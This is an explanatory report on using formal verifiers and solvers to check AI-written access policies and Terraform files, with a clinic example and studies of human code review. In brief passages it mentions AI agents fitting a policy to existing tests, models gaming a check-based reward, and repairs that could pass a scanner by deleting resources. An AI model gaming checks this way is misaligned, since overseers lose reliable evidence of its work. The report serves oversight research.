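# Formal verifiers as overseers of AI-written policies and configurations

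## What a verifier checks and what human reviewers check

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to establish that a program, or any other text a computer acts on, meets a precise requirement for every input it could receive. Engineers have long applied it to processors and railway signals, where one missed case can have serious consequences. It now has a new use because AI systems write access rules, cloud configurations, smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and ordinary code faster than people can read them, and much of this text has a meaning exact enough for another program to reason about. In this report, "artifact" means the text being checked, whether it is a policy, a configuration, a contract or a program.

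The wider problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI work that they cannot check unaided. Machine-checked proofs in mathematics are its clearest success. A small program can confirm every step of an AI-written proof, however long, so a mathematician who could not have followed the argument can still rely on the result. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, but it is usually short and uses terms that mathematicians already share. Whether practical work allows the same division of labour depends on what a verifier checks and what human reviewers were checking before it was introduced.

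### A policy for a clinic

Suppose a clinic keeps its records in a web application and wants two things: doctors may read the records of their own patients, and nobody may read a sealed record. An administrator types this into an AI system, which returns a policy in Cedar, a language for access rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.role == "treating doctor" };

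forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.sealed };
```

Here the principal is the person asking and the resource is the record. Cedar allows a request exactly when at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, so sealed records stay closed whatever the permit rule allows. The "treating doctor" role isn't tied to any particular patient, although the policy is short and the role's name sounds like what the administrator meant. Dr Osei treats Mr Lind and so holds the role, which also gives access to every other patient's unsealed record. Every doctor at the clinic treats somebody, so any doctor can read any unsealed record. A correct permit rule would use the condition `resource.patient.doctors.contains(principal)`, which is true only when the person asking is on that patient's list of doctors.

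*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in an app for sharing a music album, where a rule for anyone with the role "band member" admits the members of every band. In the paper's tests, a language model wrote Cedar policies directly from requirements, and the result permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 132 of 200 cases. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, the security engineer Vatsal Gupta describes how such policies go wrong: the model drops a condition on region or ownership, so that the rule applies everywhere, or it includes an exception but omits the prohibition it belongs to, or it turns temporary access into permanent access. Gupta gives no counts, but the clinic's policy fits his description.

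Cedar has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every text in the language means. A policy's meaning is the set of requests it permits. A specification is a precise statement of what the artifact must or must not do. Two examples for the clinic are that only people on a patient's list of doctors can read that patient's record, and that nobody can read a sealed record. A verifier is a program that decides whether an artifact meets a specification for all inputs the verifier models. Cedar's verifier translates the policy and specification into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar types. This amounts to searching for a request that the policy permits and the specification forbids.

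No such request exists for the statement about sealed records, and this result covers every doctor and record the application's data could describe, including doctors the clinic has not hired yet. For the statement about patient lists, the solver finds a request in which Dr Osei, who has the role "treating doctor", asks to read the unsealed record of Ms Haddad, whose list of doctors does not include Dr Osei. This request is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the artifact violates the specification, and an administrator who has never seen Cedar can understand it.

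The check is only as good as the statements and data model it uses. Both of the clinic's statements forbid things, so a policy that refuses every request would satisfy them. A fuller specification would also list requests that must succeed. If the application stored roles but no lists of doctors, the specification would also have to use the role, and the faulty policy would pass. In discussing the band, Vatsa and colleagues point out that once the reviewer has accepted the role as the vocabulary, no later check can reveal the misreading. A verifier also cannot detect that a list is out of date.

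More familiar methods could easily miss the fault. A test runs the artifact on inputs that somebody chose. The clinic might test that Dr Osei can read Mr Lind's record, that a receptionist cannot, and that a sealed record stays closed. The policy would pass all of these tests because nobody thought to try a doctor with another doctor's patient. A linter searches the text for known bad patterns, such as a permit rule with no condition, but this rule has a condition, so it would not match that pattern. An AI judge, meaning a language model that assesses the artifact, may well notice the problem, but it returns an opinion, so its approval does not prove that any fault is absent.

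Such opinions are now quite good but not dependable. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into Firefox, OpenSSL and other widely used software. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed 23 of them. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different fault in a file that held the flaw, so a developer acting on the report might have repaired the wrong thing. Detection also depends on the kind of error. In some very small experiments, with five short functions each, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a miscounted loop. For bugs that depended on unstated business rules, detection ranged from none to all. The clinic's mistake is closer to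 the second kind, because the policy looks normal to a reader who does not know what the clinic meant by "their own patients".

### Four questions inside one approval

A colleague who approves the clinic's policy answers several questions, usually without separating them. A verifier can take over some of these questions more fully than others.

| Question | At the clinic | What a verifier can take over |
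|---|---|---|
| Is the artifact well formed? | Does the policy parse, and do records have a field called `sealed`? | All of it |
| Does it do what the requester asked? | Do doctors get their own patients' records and no others? | The comparison, after someone has turned the request into a specification |
| Does it break a standing rule? | Can any request open a sealed record? | The comparison, for every new policy, after someone has written the rule once |
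| Should it exist at all? | Should doctors reach records through this application, and who will maintain the policy? | None of it |

Checking that a policy is well-formed is already routine. Cedar's validator rejects any policy that mentions an attribute the application does not declare, so it catches invented attributes, another fault on Gupta's list. Requests and standing rules both reach a verifier as specifications, but they require very different amounts of human work. The clinic can write its rule about sealed records once, spend a week on the wording if necessary, and then apply it to ten thousand AI-written policies. Each new request needs a new specification, and somebody has to judge whether it captures what the requester wanted.

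Deciding whether an artifact should exist is a larger part of review than it may sound. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written changes to software. The respondents did not reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, a person who would answer questions and someone to own the code afterwards, all of which an entirely correct change can lack.

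METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, compared automated tests with human review. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes as though deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, The Decoder reported. They could reject a change for poor code quality as well as for functional failures. A verifier would have caught more of the functional failures than the tests did, provided that someone had specified what the code should do, but it would not have addressed the objections about quality.

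### How much AI-written work people review

The best evidence concerns pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for approval before adding them to a shared code base. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in reasonably popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

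Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer inspects it and merges it without leaving a comment, so they may miss some human review. More importantly, thin review has long been common in open-source software. In repositories that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in 30% of the former and 31% of the latter, but they took part in different ways. Of the pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written work were instructions to an AI agent to fix or rerun something, and many of the rest were along the lines of "looks good". The dataset is another reason for caution. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that other researchers have used the same public dataset, AIDev, to draw opposite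 conclusions about the size of AI-written changes, how often projects accept them and how much review effort they take.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a smaller and more recent count, found a higher rate of human review. Of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 56% had a human reviewer. The share varied by coding tool, from a third for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, so differences in the tools and projects sampled may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

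*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms and compares those that adopted coding agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews then took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Completed work rose by 12% at most, and possibly not at all. Reviewers in these firms were evidently still reading the code, and their reading had become the bottleneck.

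Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers whose repositories had adopted AI agents. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes them to wider changes in the profession. Vendor surveys tend to report starker results. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey, paid for by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. All these figures describe program code. For access policies and cloud configurations, where one wrong line can expose a whole database, there is little evidence beyond accounts like Gupta's.

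### How well people review it

Volume matters more because even careful readers don't reliably catch errors. METR's maintainers, who knew their code bases well, also judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted months or years before. They approved only 68% of them.

Being told that an AI wrote code changes how people review it, though not obviously for the better. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them look for longer, by up to 60% on more complex code, but their eyes moved across the text in the same way, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The experiment did not measure whether they found the faults. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated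 Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes, all written by AI models. When participants were then falsely told that a person had written one of the two, some switched to that fix.

Giving human reviewers an AI assistant has helped only modestly so far. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

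*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the finding most directly relevant to verifiers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, which makes it a small specification. Several researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the program itself. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was right. They recognised correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, about as well as tossing a coin, and were equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not improve their judgments overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

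The opening example in that paper shows how small the errors can be. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI-written assertion accepts every "no", even a wrong one, and rejects a correct "yes" when the only close pair is the same number twice, although it reads like a restatement of the requirement. The experiment used functions from a standard set of exercises and assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer still has to find the rest, and a verifier would enforce a wrong assertion as strictly as a right one.

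## Access control policies: turning permissions into formulas

Access rules suit a verifier unusually well because a policy only permits or denies requests. In Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, a request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and a context, which holds facts such as the time of the request or the network address it came from. Cedar evaluates the rules against the request and the application's data about users and resources, called the entity store (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). A matching forbid rule overrides any permit rule. Rules cannot change the data, and their order does not matter, so questions about a policy become questions about the set of requests it permits.

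According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If some of the clinic's records had no `sealed` field, Cedar would ignore the forbid rule for those records but still apply the permit rule. Cedar's validator guards against this by rejecting any policy that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists.

### The clinic's policy as a formula

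The translation needs a schema, which declares what data the application holds. The clinic's could look like this:

```
entity User    { role: String };
entity Patient { doctors: Set<User> };
entity Record  { patient: Patient, sealed: Bool };
action read appliesTo { principal: [User], resource: [Record] };
```

A formula about read requests then has two main unknowns, the principal p and the record r. Each field becomes a function, such as role(p) or patient(r), and the solver may give these functions any values of the declared types, which is how one query covers every case that fits the schema. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ∈ for "is in", the AI-written policy becomes:

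```
Policy(p, r)  =  role(p) = "treating doctor"  ∧  ¬ sealed(r)
```

The part before the ∧ is the permit rule, and the part after it is the forbid rule, negated. The clinic also needs a precise version of what it wanted, and it can write that in Cedar too, as a second policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.patient.doctors.contains(principal) && !resource.sealed };
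```

```
Intended(p, r)  =  p ∈ doctors(patient(r))  ∧  ¬ sealed(r)
```

To find out whether the AI-written policy permits anything outside the intended set, the verifier passes the solver the formula Policy ∧ ¬ Intended. Both policies require an unsealed record, so the formula simplifies to:

```
role(p) = "treating doctor"  ∧  ¬ sealed(r)  ∧  ¬ (p ∈ doctors(patient(r)))
```

Nothing in the schema connects a person's role to a patient's list, so the solver can easily satisfy all three conditions:

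```
p = Dr Osei               role(p) = "treating doctor"
r = record 17             sealed(r) = false
patient(r) = Ms Haddad    doctors(Ms Haddad) = { }
```

A real solver would generate its own names, but the pattern would be the same. For the rule about sealed records, the verifier instead passes the solver Policy ∧ sealed(r). That formula contains both sealed(r) and ¬ sealed(r), so no values can satisfy it. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the policy never opens a sealed record.

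Reversing the first query, to Intended ∧ ¬ Policy, reveals a second fault. The solver can return somebody who is on Ms Haddad's list but whose role is "locum", and the AI-written policy refuses that person. Switching to the correct rule would therefore grant some new access as well as remove some, though an administrator might think it only tightens the policy. Whether such a locum exists depends on how the clinic's software assigns roles, which the schema doesn't record. The clinic could add an assumption that everyone on a patient's list has the role "treating doctor", and the reversed query would then find nothing, but that result doesn't hold for the real clinic if the assumption is false.

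### Questions a solver can answer

The same translation can help answer a few related questions. In the table, A and B are two different policies, or an old and a new version of the same policy.

| Question | Formula for the solver | Meaning if nothing satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: does A permit only what B permits? | A ∧ ¬ B | A is no more permissive than B |
| Equivalence: do A and B permit the same requests? | (A ∧ ¬ B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬ A), where ∨ means "or" | A can replace B without changing anyone's access |
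| Emptiness: does A permit anything? | A | A refuses every request |
| Always-permit: does A ever refuse this action? | ¬ A, for that action | A lets everyone perform the action |
| Change: does the new version add any access? | New ∧ ¬ Old | The edit grants nothing new |

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that compares two versions of a policy for each kind of user, action and resource. The tool reports the new version as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, and it would report the clinic's correction as incomparable. It also finds permit rules that have no effect because another permit rule already covers the same requests or a forbid rule cancels them.

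In an AWS example, a photo-sharing application had one long rule that let people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer split it into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private photos. The tool reported that the new version was less permissive because the forbid rule stopped owners from viewing their own private photos, even though the two versions look equivalent.

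This kind of comparison is particularly useful for AI-written changes because the old version serves as the specification. If someone asks an AI system to reorganise a policy without changing what it allows, a solver can check that the rewritten version allows exactly what the old one did, and nobody has to write down what the policy should do. The check won't catch mistakes carried over from the old version, and it doesn't help with a policy written from scratch.

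### What Cedar leaves out

These questions are undecidable for pairs of programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, meaning that any method will sometimes run forever or give a wrong answer. Cedar's designers left out features to keep the same questions decidable for Cedar policies. The language has no general loops, no rule can modify data, and a policy can multiply integers only by a constant. These limits allowed Cutler and colleagues to develop a translation that is both sound and complete. If the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it finds is a request the policy really would get wrong. AWS has since produced a machine-checked proof of both properties.

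Groups were the hardest part of Cedar to translate into formulas. Cedar lets users belong to groups and groups belong to other groups, and it assumes that membership is never circular. Without that assumption, a solver may produce a false alarm in which group A belongs to group B and group B belongs to group A. A rule that no group anywhere can belong to itself would prevent this, but statements about every possible group would make the problem undecidable again. Because any given policy mentions only a limited number of users and groups, the translation by Cutler and colleagues rules out circular membership among those alone, which is enough to prevent the false alarms.

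Translating and solving a comparison took 75 milliseconds on average on three small example applications. The answers hold only for the schema in use. In one test, a rewritten policy was equivalent to the original until the experimenters added one new action to the schema as a member of an existing action.

Rego, a widely used policy language, is more expressive than Cedar and lets policy writers define their own data hierarchies and ways of combining evidence. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, argue that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build because Rego is based on Datalog, for which equivalence is undecidable. But Cedar's restrictions rule out some reasonable requirements. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a standard Cedar policy is evaluated only on the current request, so it cannot limit a receptionist to twenty records an hour unless the application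 keeps the count and supplies it as data.

### From XACML to Zelkova

Earlier researchers had to work with existing policy languages. Much of their work concerned XACML, a 2003 standard for writing access rules in XML. In 2005 Fisler and colleagues published Margrave, which could check properties of policies and determine the effect of a change, but only for a limited part of XACML. Hughes and Bultan later translated a different part into formulas over true and false values. Their analysis considered only cases up to a fixed size, so it could miss violations that appear only in larger cases.

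AWS applied the idea on a much larger scale with Zelkova, an analyser for the policies that control access to its customers' cloud resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes the translation into formulas. Allow and deny statements combine in the same way as Cedar's permit and forbid rules. Users state a requirement as another policy, which sets an upper or lower bound on what the real policy permits. For example, a university could write an upper bound that permits reading course files only from its own network, and Zelkova would check whether the real policy permits anything more.

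One of their examples shows why searching the text for bad patterns isn't enough. Two policies let anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from one named source. The second policy adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition. AWS defines the prefix so that the condition also holds when a request names no source, and anyone can therefore send messages by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly marked the queue as closed to the public under the first policy and open under the second.

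AWS's policy language grew to suit its customers and was not designed for analysis. It allows wildcards in names, which make analyzing policies PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. Backes and colleagues found that two standard solvers could get stuck on certain patterns with several wildcards, so they wrote a third. It was the fastest on only 525 of two million test queries, but the others often never finished those. Zelkova returns "unknown" when every solver runs out of time or the policy uses something Zelkova cannot translate.

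This happens rarely enough for the service to be practical. Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *Zelkova*, the abstract of a talk given five years after the launch, reports over a billion solver queries a day, although one call to the service can involve several queries. These figures show that the method is fast and takes little compute, but they don't measure how many dangerous policies it has caught.

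*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose speakers built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That may be true for most policies, since a wildcard that opens a resource to the whole internet is easy to spot. The `ForAllValues` case is much harder to spot, so whether formal guarantees are worthwhile depends on how common such cases are, which usage figures don't measure.

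### Checking rules that AI systems write

A verifier can check an AI-written rule before it takes effect and send the results back to the model that wrote it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the release of one such service in March. The service controls which tools an AI agent may use. For instance, when an agent tries to issue a refund, a gateway outside the agent treats this as a request, with the refund tool as the action and the amount as part of the context. A Cedar policy then determines whether the call goes through.

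AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a system in which an administrator can write rules in plain English and a language model translates them into Cedar. The validator confirms that every tool and parameter in the result exists. Cedar Analysis then looks for logical faults, which the system uses to guide a correction. For example, a rule requiring that a customer's tier be both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never permit anything, and a discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items permits everything.

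When the administrator puts the policies into service, a second analysis examines them together. In AWS's example, one rule lets gold customers have refunds under $100 while another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers, so the first rule has no effect. By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analyser finds any problem, but a setting lets users ignore all findings. AWS reports that feedback from the checks "significantly improves" the accuracy of the generated policies but gives no figure. In its *StartPolicyGeneration* documentation, AWS advises customers to review generated policies and try them in a mode that only logs decisions before relying on them.

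Google released a comparable tool in August 2026 for CEL, the Common Expression Language, which people use to write conditions such as which software may run on a Kubernetes cluster. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) motivates the tool with the example of an AI agent that fits a policy to the existing tests, so that the policy fails on other inputs. The verifier checks whether two expressions are equivalent and whether a condition always holds. In one example, an AI agent shortens a rule that opens ports 80 and 443 in production, and drops a pair of brackets. The verifier returns a counterexample in which port 443 is open outside production. Users can also state assumptions and a conclusion that must follow from them, for example that the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator.

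Unlike Cedar, CEL lets applications add their own functions, and the verifier may have no information about what they do. A solver could then build a counterexample around a result that such a function would never return. Google's tool labels these cases "inconclusive" and reports a violation only when the counterexample doesn't depend on an unknown function. This spares users false alarms, but somebody still has to examine the inconclusive cases, and Google gives no figures on how common they are. The tool also limits how deeply it explores nested data. With such a limit, a "verified" result normally covers only structures up to that depth, much as in Hughes and Bultan's work on XACML.

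The main published measurement comes from firewalls. In *PACE*, Samdaliri and Yao had ChatGPT-5 write 1,000 firewall rules and checked them with a Python program. The program first compares each rule with lists of essential services, trusted addresses and known malicious networks, and rejects rules that apply too broadly. It then tests five fixed properties, including that no two rules of equal priority conflict and that chains of dependent rules stay short. It accepted 963 rules. The published breakdown implies that 23 of the other 37 failed the first comparison and 14 failed only because their chains were too long, although the paper calls chain length the main cause.

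That pass rate measures how often the model followed the ground rules. Samdaliri and Yao did not test whether the accepted rules would have stopped the attacks they were meant for, and their prototype did not enforce the rules on any traffic. If the model had copied an attacker's address wrongly, the rule would still have passed as long as it didn't block anything on the lists. Samdaliri and Yao acknowledge that an error in the five properties would undermine the whole guarantee.

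### What generic checks miss

AgentCore's automatic analysis relies on checks that need no knowledge of the customer's business. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* lists seven findings that the service can attach to a generated policy: that it is valid, invalid or untranslatable, or that it allows everything, allows nothing, denies everything or denies nothing. Such checks are appealing because they work immediately for every customer. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS deliberately defined "public" access so that customers could block it with one click, without supplying further information.

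The clinic's faulty policy would pass all of these generic checks. It is well formed, it permits some requests and refuses others, and neither of its rules is redundant. The checks detect only extreme errors, such as a policy that permits or refuses every request, and nearly every policy that anyone might plausibly write, right or wrong, falls between those extremes. About a third of the AI-written Cedar policies in Vatsa and colleagues' test differed from the reference policy, and generic checks would miss any of those differences that weren't extreme.

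AWS acknowledges the problem in its guidance for Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on what an agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank wants to block a transfer if the total transferred in the past twelve hours would exceed $50,000. The AI-written rule counts every transfer the agent attempted, including those that failed. A rule that counted only completed transfers would also be well formed, and the bank's request doesn't specify which it wanted. Another rule caps refunds at 2,500, which means $2,500 if the refund tool works in dollars and $25 if it works in cents. AWS validates the rules' syntax and the names they use, but it tells customers that validation cannot confirm that a policy matches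 what its author meant, and that the document's owner must make that judgement.

An organisation can do better by writing down a requirement specific to itself. Stedi, a company that stores and processes its customers' business data, had to show that nobody at Stedi could read that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes an in-house tool that checks the company's AWS policies against this requirement. A check for public access would miss a policy that let Stedi's own engineers read the data, because such a policy would not be public.

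Few organisations have people who can build such a tool, so AWS also offers IAM Access Analyzer, which *Access Control Verification for Everyone* introduces. The service reports what a policy allows so that the customer can judge whether that was intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method, which condenses a complicated policy into a few statements about who has access. A similar summary of the clinic's policy might read "users with the role 'treating doctor' can read any unsealed record". The word "any" reveals the fault, but the administrator has to notice it, and Kaufman and Murali's programmers did no better than chance at recognising wrong assertions.

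## Infrastructure code: what can be checked before deployment

The clinic also has to store its records, usually in a rented database behind a firewall, and a mistake in that setup can expose or destroy them however good the access policy is. Many organisations set up such systems with infrastructure as code, which means that a tool reads text files and creates or changes servers, networks and permissions to match. Terraform is one of the most widely used tools for this, and engineers increasingly ask AI systems to write and repair its files. Unlike Cedar, which has a complete mathematical definition, a Terraform file has effects that depend on what already exists in the cloud account and how the cloud provider handles each request, so checking the file covers only some of the possible failures.

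### From file to plan to deployment

Suppose the clinic's Terraform file contains these two blocks:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "db" {
  name = "clinic-db"
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["10.0.0.0/16"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "records" {
  identifier                  = "clinic-records"
  engine                      = "postgres"
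  instance_class              = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage           = 100
  username                    = "clinic"
  manage_master_user_password = true
  skip_final_snapshot         = true
  vpc_security_group_ids      = [aws_security_group.db.id]
}
```

Each block declares something that should exist: a firewall that admits database traffic from the clinic's internal addresses, and a database behind it. The file doesn't give the steps for creating these resources. Terraform records what it has already created in a state file. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and with the live settings of the resources recorded there, then works out what to create, change or delete. `terraform apply` carries out the plan by sending requests to AWS through a plug-in called a provider.

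Nothing in this file encrypts the database's storage, and the default is no encryption. Suppose a security tool reports this and an AI system adds the line `storage_encrypted = true`. The line is correct, but AWS cannot encrypt an existing database of this kind in place, so the plan includes the following:

```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "records" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
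    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the clinic's records and create an empty, encrypted database. The `skip_final_snapshot` line would prevent it from saving a copy first.

### What each check establishes

The usual first check, `terraform validate`, reads only the configuration. It confirms that the syntax is correct, required fields are present and every reference points to something the file declares. It would catch a database that referred to an undeclared firewall, but it would accept a firewall open to the whole internet, and it accepts the encryption line.

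Running `terraform plan` compares a configuration with the existing infrastructure and applies more of the provider's own rules. *TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) calls a configuration "deployable" if this command succeeds, although the command deploys nothing. Success means only that Terraform could produce a plan. In the clinic example, the command succeeds but the plan would delete the database, so a person or another tool still has to examine the plan.

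Open Policy Agent can do that automatically. It is a general-purpose program that evaluates rules, written in the Rego language, against structured data such as an exported Terraform plan. The clinic could use this rule:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
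```

The rule rejects the plan, and an engineer can then arrange a migration that copies the records first.

Jana and colleagues describe all three checks as "formal verification oracles", but they also compare a Rego policy to a unit test, which is closer to what it does. The rule's result is exact, but only for this plan, which Terraform computed from one configuration, one set of input values and one state of the account. This limit hardly matters for a ban on deleting databases, because the clinic can run the rule on every plan before applying it.

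Formal verification matters more when a requirement covers many cases within one plan, such as "nobody outside the clinic's network can reach the database". A simple Rego rule might reject any firewall that admits `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers every IPv4 address. An AI-written file could instead admit the two halves of that range, `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, and the rule would accept it. An SMT solver that treats addresses as numbers would find an outside address that gets through.

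Some solver-based analysis already exists for infrastructure. Terraform files often contain access policies written in AWS's own policy language, which Zelkova can analyse. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes InfraFix, which uses an SMT solver to repair files for Terraform and three other tools. InfraFix succeeded in 95.7% of 254,288 repair scenarios, but it has to infer the system state each file would produce, so its repairs depend on those inferences being right.

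Most published evidence on AI-written infrastructure relies on simpler tools, security scanners such as Checkov or Trivy. Scanners apply hundreds of ready-made rules, many of which check a single setting, such as whether a disk is encrypted. They are closer to the linters described earlier than to a verifier.

### Using the checks to train a model

Jana and colleagues used `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and Rego policies to build training data and then score a model's answers. They started with 279,410 configurations from GitHub and kept the 117,520 that used AWS and a few supporting tools. When a configuration failed `terraform validate`, they gave the error message to a commercial language model, which had up to five attempts to repair the configuration. After removing duplicates, they repeated the process with `terraform plan`. This left 89,843 configurations, about 59% of which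 had needed repair at the planning stage.

For each configuration, the language model then wrote a plain-English request that the configuration would satisfy, followed by a Rego policy meant to capture the request. If the configuration failed the policy, the model revised the policy rather than the configuration. This produced a usable policy in about 71% of cases. The team built two datasets from this material: TF-Gen, with 152,475 tasks that ask for a new configuration, and TF-Mutn, with 52,516 tasks that ask for a change to an existing one. The repair loops cost about $15,000.

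They used the data to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each version first learned to imitate the reference configurations. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was:

```
0                                     fails terraform validate
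0.5                                   passes validate, fails terraform plan
1 + (rules passed / rules in policy)  passes both
```

The table gives the share of answers from the larger version that passed `terraform plan` and every rule in the policy. IaC-Eval, an earlier benchmark from 2024, has 458 requests for AWS configurations. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 19.4% of IaC-Eval's tasks when that benchmark appeared, compared with 86.6% on a set of general programming exercises.

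| Test set | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval (458 new configurations) | 15.5% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| TF-Gen test set (704 new configurations) | 6.4% | 11.9% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| TF-Mutn test set (740 changes) | 35.5% | 43.9% | 55.1% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 6 to 11 percentage points on top of imitation, so the checks evidently provide a useful training signal, though models can also game such a reward. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

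On the TF-Gen test set, 70% of the trained model's answers passed `terraform plan` but only 18% satisfied the whole policy. The policies may account for some of that gap. Because the language model revised each policy until the reference configuration passed, a policy could require incidental details of that configuration and reject an equally good alternative. Cloud experts reviewed a sample of the policies, and in 91% of their ratings they judged that the policy captured the request to a "significant" extent. This suggests the policies were relevant, but the experts weren't asked how often a policy would reject a good alternative, and in the extreme an AI-written Rego policy can block everything.

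### A repair that changed the wrong setting

Chauhan tested whether AI systems can repair faults that a scanner has already found. One of the faulty files set up AWS servers without encrypting their disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a valid file that changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false but left the disks unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might have approved the change, because taking a server off the public internet looks like a security improvement. A second Checkov scan found the original fault, and given that result, the model added the encryption setting on its next attempt.

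The full experiment used 50 Terraform files and 20 files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A repair counted as a "verified fix" if the file could still be parsed, the original finding was gone and no new finding had appeared. When simply asked to fix the file, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a verified fix for 46% of the Terraform files, Sonnet 4.6 for 44% and the open model Llama 4 Maverick for 50%. With up to two retries guided by the scanner's output, the rates rose to 92%, 68% and 70%. Almost all the gains came from the first retry. In three cases Sonnet failed with feedback after succeeding without it, apparently because it overcorrected.

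The plain request did not name the fault the scanner had found, so some of the low initial rates reflect guessing. But naming the fault did not help by itself. When the prompt gave the rule and asked for a structured answer, the rates fell to between 32% and 42%. Chauhan suggests that the answer format caused errors and that the models focused too narrowly on one resource in files where several had the same fault.

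The faulty files came from Checkov's own test suite, and Checkov supplied both the feedback and the final score. The 92% therefore measures how often Opus could remove a particular Checkov finding without causing another. None of the three tests shows that the file still sets up what its owner needs, and a model could pass them by deleting the faulty resource from a longer file. The experiment also doesn't run `terraform plan` against existing infrastructure. The clinic's encryption line would remove the finding and could count as a verified fix, even though applying it would delete the records.

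### Deployable, wanted and secure

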